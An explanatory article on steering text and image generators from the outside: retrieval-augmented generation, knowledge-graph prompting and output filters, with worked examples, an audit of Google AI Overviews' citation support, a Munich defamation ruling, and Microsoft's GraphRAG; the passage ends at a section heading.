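# Surface-level control of language and image generators: retrieval, knowledge-graph prompting and output filters

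## What surface-level control is

Surface-level control means steering a text or image generator without changing the generator itself. A generator is a trained model that produces text or images from a prompt, which is everything the model receives for one request. For example, an operator can add a news article to a user's question before it reaches the model, or run a check that blocks a violent picture before the user sees it. Retraining the model on better data or altering its internal calculations while it runs is not surface-level control.

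The idea of surface-level control depends on the distinction between a model and the system built around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Surface-level control is applied to the system. Understanding what it leaves unchanged requires a rough knowledge of what happens between the prompt and the answer.

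### Text, one token at a time

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given the string "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and after good training "Berlin" should be among the most probable. A decoding rule then picks one token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable one. This can make the text repetitive, according to *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), so many systems instead pick at random from the few most probable tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the string and repeats the calculation until the model produces a special end marker or the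 text reaches a length limit.

A language model computes each prediction in many stages. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token first becomes a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Each layer has two main parts, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Attention adds information from relevant earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network then refines each list separately. The last layer produces the next-token probabilities. The intermediate lists are the model's internal states, and they differ from prompt to prompt.

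A model's weights are the numbers that fix how strongly one part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts them over a huge body of text, and afterwards they stay fixed while the model answers. Whatever the model can produce about Germany without help comes from them. But the model still responds to what it reads. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a few worked examples in the prompt can enable it to do a new task with no weight updates. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from a Georgetown University research centre, stresses that the model has no built-in way to check whether its output is correct.

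### Images, out of noise

Some image generators also work token by token, but many text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, sets out the procedure. During training, the developer takes a clean picture x₀, mixes in random noise ε, and has the network estimate the noise. The mixture at step t is

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

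where āₜ shrinks from almost 1 towards 0 as t grows. At āₜ = 0.25, for example, the mixture contains the picture at half strength and the noise at 0.87. After enough practice the network can estimate the noise in a mixture of any strength.

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the remaining noise, and the program removes part of that estimate and adds a little fresh randomness. Early versions needed a thousand steps or more, but later ones skip most of them. A separate encoder turns the user's text into lists of numbers, which the network takes as extra input at every step. A prompt such as "a dog on a beach" therefore influences each small correction, moving the result towards that scene.

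Latent diffusion models do all this on a compressed version of the picture to save computation. In one design that Shirvani describes, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, is compressed to 4,096 numbers. A decoder then turns the finished result back into pixels.

### Four places to intervene

Both kinds of generator fit one scheme. Prasad, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Knowledge Enter?*, write it as a chain of states,

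h₀ → h₁ → … → h_T = x

in which a step function f, with weights θ, computes each state from the one before. For a language model the state is the text so far, and f adds a token. For a diffusion model it is the half-cleaned image, and f removes some noise. Prasad and colleagues want to know where outside knowledge, such as a rule book or a database, can enter this chain and make the output x more often correct. They sort methods into four layers by the part of the chain that each method changes.

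In the strict sense, *surface* methods change the prompt p into another prompt p′ before generation starts, or the output x into another output x′ after it stops. They do not directly edit the step function, the intermediate states or the weights. A different prompt still leads to different internal states, and it takes experiments to find out how different.

*Trajectory* methods change the step function while the generator runs. One example is classifier-free guidance, a common technique in diffusion models. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. With a guidance strength of w, the program uses (1 + w) times the prompted estimate minus w times the unprompted one. If the two estimates at some point in the image are 0.5 and 0.2, and w is 3, the result is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4.

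*Latent* methods leave the step function unchanged and edit a state. For example, Prompt-to-Prompt, an image-editing method, overwrites the attention maps that link regions of the image being generated to words in the prompt.

*Parametric* methods change a model's weights or architecture before anyone makes a request. DreamBooth, for example, trains a diffusion model further on pictures of a particular subject, so that the model can then generate images of it.

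Some methods straddle two layers, and Prasad and colleagues then classify them as combinations.

Errors are classified in a similar way. A prompt-level error comes from a missing or ambiguous prompt, as when someone asks for "a bat" and gets the animal instead of the sports gear. A structural error arises during generation even though the prompt was clear, as when a user asks for a red cube to the left of a blue ball and the picture swaps their positions. A distributional error comes from what the model learned in training. Ji and colleagues give the example of a training set in which every doctor is a man. A model trained on it will keep producing men for the prompt "doctor".

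Prasad and colleagues then rate the layers on controllability and interpretability. They define controllability as how precisely someone can target a specific requirement with a method, and interpretability as whether someone can directly inspect the change and its effect on the output.

| Layer | What changes | Controllability | Interpretability | Cost | How long the effect lasts | Errors within reach |
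|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Prompt or output | Low | High | Low | One generation | Prompt-level |
| Trajectory | Step function | High | Low | Moderate | One generation, renewed at each step | Structural |
| Latent | Intermediate state | High | Low | Moderate | One generation, and later steps may weaken it | Structural |
| Parametric | Weights or architecture | Low | Low | High | Permanent | Distributional |

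Prasad and colleagues judge that surface-level control needs few resources and is easy to inspect, but is shallow. They derive these ratings from the definitions and list the lack of measurements among the limitations of their work. Their one experiment, on hateful images, tests combinations of layers rather than the ratings.

The last entry in the surface row is the most doubtful. It fits methods that act on the input well enough, but a filter on finished output works the same way whatever caused the fault. Prasad and colleagues themselves imagine a model that predicts camera images from a rocket assembly line, together with a rule book that lists which parts may be present at each of 21 stages. A filter rejects any predicted image in which the nose cone appears too early. The fault here is the model's error about the order of events, not a badly worded prompt, yet a surface method catches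 it. The filter cannot make the model predict the right image, however, and the table has only one column for both catching an error and correcting it.

The classes overlap even on the input side. Suppose a model trained in 2025 names the wrong holder of an office that changed hands in 2026. The error is prompt-level because the prompt lacked the new name. But the weights lack it too, and Prasad and colleagues count missing concepts as distributional. Adding a current news article to the prompt can correct the answer, but the weights still lack the name, so the model will get it wrong again on the next request without the article. "Prompt-level" could therefore end up meaning only "whatever a better prompt would have fixed", which would make the claim about reach true by definition.

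*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, November 2026) reviews 116 works on reducing false statements from language models without retraining them. It sorts the methods by what they edit: the evidence in the prompt, the token scores, the internal states, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision whether to answer. Token scores correspond roughly to the trajectory layer and internal states to the latent one. The other three categories divide surface-level control more finely. Together they contain 19 works, compared with 48 on internal states, though the gap partly reflects the review's emphasis.

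In Huang's comparison of representative methods, the surface methods need only a text interface to the model, whereas the others need token probabilities or access to the network's internal activity. This helps anyone who rents a model from someone else. But the surface methods add work to every request. FreshPrompt lengthens the prompt with search results. RARR searches for evidence on a finished draft, checks whether the two agree, and revises the draft. Retraining costs far more at the outset but adds nothing per request, so "low cost" is a safer description of a trial than of a service with millions of users.

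### Retrieval, knowledge graphs and filters

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fetches documents or images relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. The material may come from the open web or a company's internal database.

Knowledge-graph prompting uses a more structured source, a knowledge graph, which stores facts as entities joined by named relations, such as "aspirin, treats, headache". The program selects the relevant facts and uses them to extend or rewrite the prompt.

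An output filter is a separate check that blocks, replaces or repairs what a generator has produced. It is often a second model trained on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Ji and colleagues note that many such tools began in social media moderation, and that labelling often harms the mental health of the workers who do it. Operators can screen prompts in the same way before the generator receives them. Bengio and colleagues rate input and output filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but add that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

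Added evidence can itself introduce errors, which Huang illustrates with another change of office. If a passage names the previous holder and the question asks who holds the office today, a model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but factually wrong. A system can therefore score well on faithfulness to its sources while repeating their mistakes, so a test result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers measured faithfulness or factual accuracy.

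### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

Retrieval and filtering both need a way to tell whether two items concern the same thing. A common one is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image so that similar items lie close together. Early word embeddings counted how often other words appeared nearby. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, "pie" appeared near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" appeared near it twice, which gives "cherry" the embedding (442, 2). Two made-up embeddings serve for comparison, (60, 1) for "strawberry", a rarer word, and (3, 500) for "software".

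Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "cherry" and "strawberry" this gives (442 × 60 + 2 × 1) / (442.0 × 60.0), or almost exactly 1, so the two lists point in almost the same direction. For "cherry" and "software" it gives (442 × 3 + 2 × 500) / (442.0 × 500.0), or about 0.01, so the words are almost unrelated. The lower frequency of "strawberry" does not affect the result. Modern embeddings come from trained networks instead of counts, and a person can no longer tell what each number stands for.

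CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI, extends the method to pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one network to embed images and another to embed texts, using 400 million pairs of pictures and accompanying text from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false pairings. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion false pairings.

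The result is a single space for both texts and pictures. For example, the words "a photo of a dog" might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a picture of a dog (0.6, 0.8), and a picture of a car (0.6, −0.8), though real embeddings contain many more numbers. All three vectors have length 1, so the similarity is the numerator of the formula. The words score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with the dog picture and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 with the car picture. A search program can use such scores to find pictures for a sentence, and a filter can use them to compare a new picture with a description of something forbidden. CLIP learned which texts accompany which pictures on the internet, so a high score is evidence only of that kind of match, not that the text is true.

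### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To turn scores into decisions, the operator chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks any output that scores at or above it. The filter can mistakenly block a harmless output, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative.

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 pictures a day, of which 100 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter stops 90 of the harmful pictures and misses 10. It also stops 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 2 per cent. More than two thirds of the blocked pictures are therefore harmless, even though the filter judges 98 per cent of harmless pictures correctly. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.8, false positives fall from 198 to 30, but false negatives rise from 10 to 30. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the operator needs a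 score that better separates harmful from harmless pictures.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because at the threshold of 0.5 this filter classifies about 97.9 per cent of all pictures correctly, while one that blocked nothing would be correct for about 99 per cent. More informative figures are the false-positive rate (the share of harmless outputs that are blocked), the false-negative rate (the share of harmful outputs that get through) and a rough estimate of how common harmful outputs are. Operators usually set the threshold by testing the filter on examples whose correct labels they already know, which Huang counts as a separate item of preparation work. The chosen threshold may suit actual use poorly if those examples differ from what users later ask for.

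### Three questions for every case

*What does the control cost?* Computing time, delay and preparation all count, and so do the harmless outputs that a filter blocks.

Prasad and colleagues rate surface control highly for how easily outsiders can inspect it, because every change is visible in the prompt or the output. Yet a user who types p may never see p′, and a user whose image is withheld does not learn its score or the threshold. The operator can look these up, but other people can see them only if the operator chooses to show them.

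*Which errors does the control correct?* Evaluating a changed prompt requires checking whether it improves the output on requests that failed before and whether it causes failures on requests that used to succeed. Evaluating a filter requires knowing how often it blocks acceptable outputs, how often it lets unacceptable ones through, and whether the user receives a repaired version, a new attempt or nothing when an output is blocked.

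## Google's AI Overviews: answers written from retrieved pages

AI Overviews are short answers that a language model writes and Google places above its ordinary search results. They are probably the most widely seen product built on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's July 2025 figure of more than 2 billion users. The paper's audit is the main outside evidence on how well the answers match the pages they link to.

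### From a document to a cited answer

Before a RAG system can answer questions, a program splits its documents into passages, since a whole website would rarely fit in a prompt. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Short passages make the search more precise but lose context. If one passage ends with a minister's name and the next begins "She resigned in May", a search for the minister may miss the resignation.

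An encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, which the program stores in an index. When a question arrives, a second encoder embeds it, and the program looks for the passages that match it best. Lewis and colleagues scored each match by the inner product, which is the cosine formula without the division by the lengths. Comparing a question with all 21 million passages would be slow, so they used an approximate search that skips most of them.

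The program adds the best passages to the prompt, and the generator writes its answer token by token as usual. To add citations, the program can number the passages and instruct the model to put the right number after each statement. The model generates these numbers like any other token, so it can generate the wrong one. Alternatively, the program can compare the finished answer with the passages and link sentences to passages that resemble them, whether or not the model relied on those passages.

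### The formula of 2020

Lewis and colleagues coined the term RAG, according to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), but their model did more than lengthen a prompt. It wrote a separate answer from each retrieved passage and combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a retrieved passage. The sum runs over the best few passages. The first factor is the probability the retriever gives the passage, and the second is the probability the generator gives the answer, given that passage.

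Suppose someone asks who the mayor of a town is, and the search returns two articles. The newer article, with a match score of 3.1, names Ruiz, and the older one, with a score of 2.0, names her predecessor, Okafor. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e to each score, which gives 22.2 and 7.4, and divides each result by their sum. The newer article gets a probability of 0.75 and the older one 0.25.

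The generator gives "Ruiz" a probability of 0.9 after reading the newer article and 0.2 after reading the older one. For "Okafor" the figures are 0.05 and 0.7. The totals are

- Ruiz: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725
- Okafor: 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.2125

so the model answers "Ruiz". The sum also shows how much each article contributed. The newer one supplied 0.675 of the 0.725, or 93 per cent.

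For an answer of several tokens, p(y | x, z) is the product of the token probabilities, with the same passage used for every token. Lewis and colleagues also built a version that combines the passages afresh before each token. In an example with two equally weighted passages and a two-token answer, one passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Using the same passage for both tokens gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. Combining the passages at each token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The token-by-token version can therefore draw parts of one answer from different documents.

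Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the generator together. The training data contained questions and answers but no labels showing which passage to retrieve. If a passage made the correct answer more probable, training moved the question's embedding closer to the passage's embedding. They kept the passage encoder fixed because updating it would have meant repeatedly re-embedding all 21 million passages.

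Most current systems use neither the joint training nor the sum. A developer takes a finished search engine and a finished language model, puts all the chosen passages into one prompt, and generates one answer. This is surface-level control in the strict sense because the developer doesn't change the model's weights, whereas Lewis and colleagues did. These systems have no counterpart to the 93 per cent in the mayor example, because the passages mix inside the network and no term in the calculation measures how much each one contributed.

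### What retrieval costs

Lewis and colleagues found that a model with retrieval could outperform a much larger one without it. Their generator had 400 million weights, not counting the encoders. Its answers exactly matched the answer key for 44.5 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard test. T5, a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval, scored 34.5 per cent. The researchers also showed that they could update their system's information by swapping the index, with no further training.

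However, retrieval adds computation to every request. Lewis and colleagues trained with five or ten passages per question, so the generator processed 500 or 1,000 extra words to answer a question of perhaps ten words. Their version that ties the whole answer to one passage also needs a separate calculation for each passage.

Whether retrieval costs less than retraining depends on traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that retraining a model on new documents costs $1 million and retrieval adds a tenth of a cent to each request. Retrieval is then cheaper up to a billion requests between updates. A company's internal help desk would never reach that number, but Google's search engine handles billions of queries a day. Google can avoid some of this work by storing answers to popular queries, as Xu and colleagues suspect it does. Retraining could not fully replace retrieval at any price, because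 a model trained last month has no access to this morning's news.

### How Google chooses pages

Google has integrated its main search ranking systems into AI Overviews, which present information "backed up by top web results", according to its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). A custom version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the text and also works with Google's knowledge graph. A page can appear as a supporting link only if it is in Google's index and eligible for an ordinary search snippet, according to Google's *AI features and your website*.

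The model can write related queries for a single question, and the system runs them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

In November 2026 Google published a documentation page for website owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. It covers how Google chooses the pages it links to, how it checks responses and links for accuracy, and what owners can do if an Overview misattributes their content. Schwartz (2026) reported on it for the search industry in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*. Xu and colleagues, who finished their audit before this page appeared, wrote that Google had not documented how it chose sources. They also point out that Google names broad types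 of query for which it withholds Overviews, such as sensitive or dangerous topics, but does not publish the criteria or thresholds.

### The audit of 2026

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis collected trending searches from Google Trends and used a program to submit 55,393 queries to Google from Virginia. They used a fresh browser for each query so that earlier searches could not affect the results. Google returned an Overview for 7,583 queries, or 13.7 per cent. It did so for 64.7 per cent of questions but only 9.5 per cent of other queries.

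The program also saved the ordinary search results and the linked pages. A typical Overview had eight links. On average, 29.8 per cent of the linked domains appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same query, so the first page is a poor guide to what the model received. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google uses different criteria to select sources for Overviews and for the first page. But query fan-out could account for much of the gap, since a page that ranks high for "best herbicides for lawns" may not rank high for the original question.

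The linked sources were fairly good. Xu and colleagues used a 0-to-1 credibility score for news domains that combines expert and public ratings. Linked pages averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for first-page results. Social media and similar platforms made up 14.2 per cent of the links, compared with 41.4 per cent on the first page. However, the credibility score covers only about 60 per cent of the links, and the difference in credibility disappeared when Xu and colleagues tried a measure based on how news sites link to one another.

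To test the text itself, the researchers had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each Overview into single-fact claims that make sense on their own. An Overview about the 2026 National Football League draft, for example, became 13 claims, including "The 2026 NFL Draft is a three-day event." They then gave the model the claims and the full text of the linked pages, and it assigned each claim one of five labels.

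| Label | Relation to the linked pages | Example of a claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | Pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave this time for 2025) | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Pages disagree | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gave 2023) | 1,367 | 1.4% |
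| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page described a loop around it, without entering orbit) | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS | 6,840 | 7.0% |

Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0 per cent fell under the last three labels, which Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Omission was the main failure, about 2.6 times as common as contradiction. Every claim had support in 41.9 per cent of the Overviews, while fewer than half the claims had support in 2.7 per cent.

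Two people checked samples of the model's work. They judged only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims faulty, but found that the model had missed 273 facts. In the football example, the model left ESPN out of its list of claims, though the Overview named it as one of four channels that would broadcast the draft. The checkers also reviewed 100 labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two were too generous to Google. With only 20 labels of each kind, one mistake changes the accuracy for that label by five percentage points, so the check can rule out large errors but not small ones.

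The 11.0 per cent is probably too high because the program did not read social media pages, so a claim that rested on a linked YouTube video would count as omitted. Xu and colleagues calculated that the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent if every omitted or contradicted claim in an Overview with such a link had support there. Pages about weather and school closures caused a similar problem because they had changed by the time the program saved them. However, the Oscars example shows a reason to count the vague claims as unsupported, which would raise the rate to 15.4 per cent.

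The sample also differs from everyday use, since about half of the queries were about sport. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8 per cent, but this figure comes from only 74 Overviews. The instructions for splitting Overviews into claims also excluded advice and recommendations. Advice to a patient to stop taking a medicine would therefore not have been counted, whatever the linked pages recommended.

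The quality of the sources barely correlated with how well the claims were supported (about 0.045, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Xu and colleagues infer that better sources alone would probably not reduce the number of unsupported claims. This is plausible, because a model can misreport a good page as easily as a bad one. But the correlation covers only sources that Google had already selected, so it is weak evidence about what would happen with much worse ones.

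### Unsupported claims and false claims

Xu and colleagues measured whether the linked pages supported each claim, not whether the claim was true, so an unsupported claim could still be correct. Coachella tickets may well have been on sale at AXS, even though none of the linked pages mentioned it. A false claim copied from a linked page would count as supported.

The company Oumi tested accuracy instead, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and repeated the test in February 2026 with Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent. The resulting error rate of 9 per cent is not comparable with the audit's 11.0 per cent, because the two figures measure different failures on different questions.

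The difference also affects what retrieval can correct. Retrieval supplies facts that the model lacks, and the rise from 34.5 to 44.5 per cent in the 2020 experiments suggests that this helps a lot, but it does not force the generator to keep to those facts. Google claims that Overviews generally do not hallucinate as other language models might, and credits the link to retrieved pages. Even by the audit's lowest estimate, however, about one claim in nineteen is unsupported.

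### What a citation lets a reader check

Prasad and colleagues rate surface-level control as easy to inspect, and AI Overviews support that rating in one respect. A reader can open a link and check whether the page supports the sentence, which is impossible with an answer that comes only from a model's weights. The audit was possible only because the Overviews included links.

Checking an Overview against its linked pages takes effort, and Overviews make people less likely to visit those pages. In a field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent. This also costs publishers money, since at least half of the linked pages earn advertising income from visits.

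A reader who opens the link learns whether the page supports the claim, but not whether the model took the claim from there. A page can support a claim that the model got elsewhere. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8 per cent of the time. Some of these answers may have come from combining clues in the passages, but others probably came from what the model had learned in training.

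Lewis and colleagues also examined how their system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had a high weight just before the system began the title. After the title's first token, the weights on the passages evened out, which suggests that the model no longer needed any particular passage. When the researchers gave the words "The Sun" to the same generator without retrieval, it completed the title. The passage had prompted the choice of book, but the rest of the title came from the model's parameters, so a citation to that passage would have been correct but would have explained only part of the output.

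In the audit, overviews about the weather gave temperatures and wind speeds that, according to Xu and colleagues, came from Google's structured weather feeds and not from the text of the linked pages. A reader could still reasonably check the figures on a linked weather site.

Where an error came from matters to anyone who wants to fix it, though it may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true. If a retrieved page was wrong, someone can correct the page or remove it from the index, but changing the index will not help if the model used learned knowledge instead of a correct page.

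According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining grounding*, a well-documented answer includes the passages behind it, the queries that found them, and the part of the answer that each source supports. In an Overview, the reader sees links attached to sections of the text. Google does not show the prompt, the extra queries, or any pages that the model received but did not link to.

An outsider also cannot count on seeing the same answer twice. Xu and colleagues compared Overviews for queries that trended on more than one day. Only 0.06 per cent of the pairs had the same text, and 0.24 per cent had the same set of links. On average, 16 per cent of the distinct links in a pair appeared in both Overviews, which is roughly two shared links if each Overview has eight. Some of this change is to be expected for topics in the news, but it means that anyone who wants to complain about an Overview needs to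 save a copy.

### The Munich judgment

Two Munich publishing companies had saved copies of AI Overviews about their online shop. In January 2026, someone typed the shop's name into Google, which suggested adding the German word for "scam". The Overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, including subscription traps and frequent name changes. Its first link led to a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

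The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. On 24 February it asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. Google argued that the matter was therefore no longer urgent, and that bad reviews and forum posts supported some of the statements.

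On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted most of the injunction that the publishers had asked for (LG München I, 2026). Google must stop making the listed claims about them or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault to get the order, which does not award damages.

The dispute was about whose statement an Overview is. Under German case law, a search engine company that merely lists other people's pages usually has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. Google claimed this protection, but the court refused it because the Overview evaluated the results in its own words and arrangement and, above all, contained claims that none of the linked pages made. In the audit's terms, these were omitted claims. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and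 the theory of liability unusual.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check the pages, but held that this does not free the author of a false statement from liability. It compared Overviews to newspaper headlines, for which publishers are liable even to readers who never open the paper, and added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

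The judges also held that Google could have compared the Overview with the pages behind it, without contacting the owners of those pages, and had failed to do so even after the complaint. Such a check amounts to an output filter, and it would have had a good chance of catching this error because the first linked page never mentioned the publishers. Retrieving more pages would not necessarily have prevented the error, since the retrieved warning was genuine but the model applied it to the wrong company.

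The judgment is not final. Google told the press that it would appeal and that the vast majority of Overviews are accurate, according to the Deutsche Welle report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

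## GraphRAG: prompting a language model from a knowledge graph

Passage retrieval, the method behind AI Overviews, works best when a single passage contains the answer. Suppose someone asks where the author of *Lady Susan* was born. One document names Jane Austen as the author, and another gives her birthplace without mentioning the book. The second document resembles the question only weakly, so the search may miss it. A knowledge graph attaches both facts to the entity "Jane Austen", so a program can follow the links from the book to the birthplace.

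Some developers query a graph that already exists, such as Wikidata. Others have a language model build a graph from their own documents. Microsoft gave the name GraphRAG to a system that builds its own graph, but researchers now use the name for both approaches.

### Querying an existing graph

*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) describes a simple method that needs no training. It begins with entity linking, which finds the names in a question and matches them to entries in the graph. "Lady Susan" must be matched to the book and not to a woman with that title, or every later step will use facts about the wrong entity.

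The program then fetches the facts attached to the entity. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. Baek and colleagues fetch only the triples that touch an entity named in the question. This would stop at Jane Austen, because the question about her birthplace takes two linked facts, or two hops. A program that also fetches the neighbours' triples might return these five:

- (Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen)
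- (Lady Susan, genre, epistolary novel)
- (Jane Austen, place of birth, Steventon)
- (Jane Austen, place of death, Winchester)
- (Jane Austen, sibling, Cassandra Austen)

The first and third triples form the path to the answer. The program now turns the triples into text, for example with a sentence template for each relation, and puts them in front of the question:

> Use these facts to answer the question.
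> Jane Austen wrote Lady Susan.
> Lady Susan is an epistolary novel.
> Jane Austen's place of birth is Steventon.
> Jane Austen's place of death is Winchester.
> Cassandra Austen is a sibling of Jane Austen.
> Where was the author of Lady Susan born?

The facts don't have to be written as sentences, since Baek and colleagues found that bare triples in brackets also work well. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tried seven formats and several orderings on six recent models, and found that the order made no measurable difference. The two formats that gave relations as Wikidata codes (such as P166 for "award received") instead of readable names scored worst on one-hop questions.

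Real entities have many more triples than this. In one test set that Baek and colleagues used, 27 per cent of the questions led to more than 1,000 triples. The number also multiplies with each hop. If every entity had 60 neighbours, two hops could reach 3,600 entities. Baek and colleagues therefore embed the question and each triple, and keep only the triples most similar to the question.

In *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), a language model proposes a sequence of relations, such as "written by, then place of birth", and the program retrieves only paths that match it. But this method trains the model on the graph beforehand, so it goes beyond surface-level control.

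How much the facts help depends on what the model already knows. In one test by Baek and colleagues, adding even randomly chosen triples about the entities in the question raised the accuracy of a model with 0.8 billion weights from 7.0 to 21.6 per cent. Adding random triples raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, only from 63.6 to 65.9 per cent.

### Building a graph from documents

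Most organisations have documents but no knowledge graph. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's GraphRAG, which was designed for these organisations' document collections, and in particular for broad questions about their main themes. Passage retrieval handles these questions badly because no single passage contains the answer.

A program first splits the documents into chunks of 600 tokens. A language model then lists the entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. In one example, a passage reports that the chipmaker NeoChip has just begun trading on a stock exchange and that Quantum Systems acquired it in 2016. The model extracts both companies and the relationship that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until it went public. The passage gives no end date for the ownership, and a parent company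 can keep shares after a subsidiary goes public, so the graph now contains an inference that may be wrong. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships may not appear explicitly in the text.

The program merges entities with identical names and combines their descriptions. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, groups of entities with many links among themselves and few to the rest. It splits these into smaller communities until no further split is possible.

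Next, the language model writes a report on each community, starting with the smallest. The program fills the prompt with descriptions of the best-connected entities and relationships first, up to 8,000 tokens. If the material on a larger community does not fit, the program substitutes the shorter reports on the smaller communities within it.

All of this happens before anyone asks a question. When someone does, the program shuffles the reports from one level of the hierarchy and divides them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates how helpful that answer is from 0 to 100. For a question about privacy law, an answer drawn from reports on regulation might score 85, and one drawn from reports on chip design might score 0. The program discards the answers that score 0 and puts the rest into a last prompt, the most helpful first. The model writes the final answer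 from that prompt.

### The original evaluation

Edge and colleagues tested the system on about 1 million tokens of technology podcast transcripts and 1.7 million tokens of news articles. For each collection, a language model generated five types of user, five tasks per user and five questions per task, which gave 125 questions. A language model then compared pairs of answers from different systems, five times per pair.

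Systems that covered the whole collection beat passage retrieval on comprehensiveness in 72 to 83 per cent of comparisons for the podcasts and 72 to 80 per cent for the news. They also won on diversity, meaning the range of perspectives in an answer, in 75 to 82 per cent of comparisons for the podcasts and 62 to 71 per cent for the news. Passage retrieval gave more direct answers, as the researchers had expected.

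They also counted the factual claims in each answer. GraphRAG's answers about the news contained 31.6 to 34.2 claims on average, depending on the level of the reports, compared with 25.2 for passage retrieval. This supports the judgments about comprehensiveness, but the researchers did not measure how many claims were false.

The most informative comparison was with a system that used no graph and applied the same procedure of batches and partial answers directly to the original text. Its answers about the news contained an average of 32.9 claims, and its claim counts did not differ from GraphRAG's by a statistically significant amount. The gain over passage retrieval therefore seems to come mainly from covering the whole collection. The graph reduced the amount of text needed for this coverage. For the podcasts, the top-level reports came to 26,657 tokens per question, compared with 1,014,611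 for the full text.

### Which questions benefit

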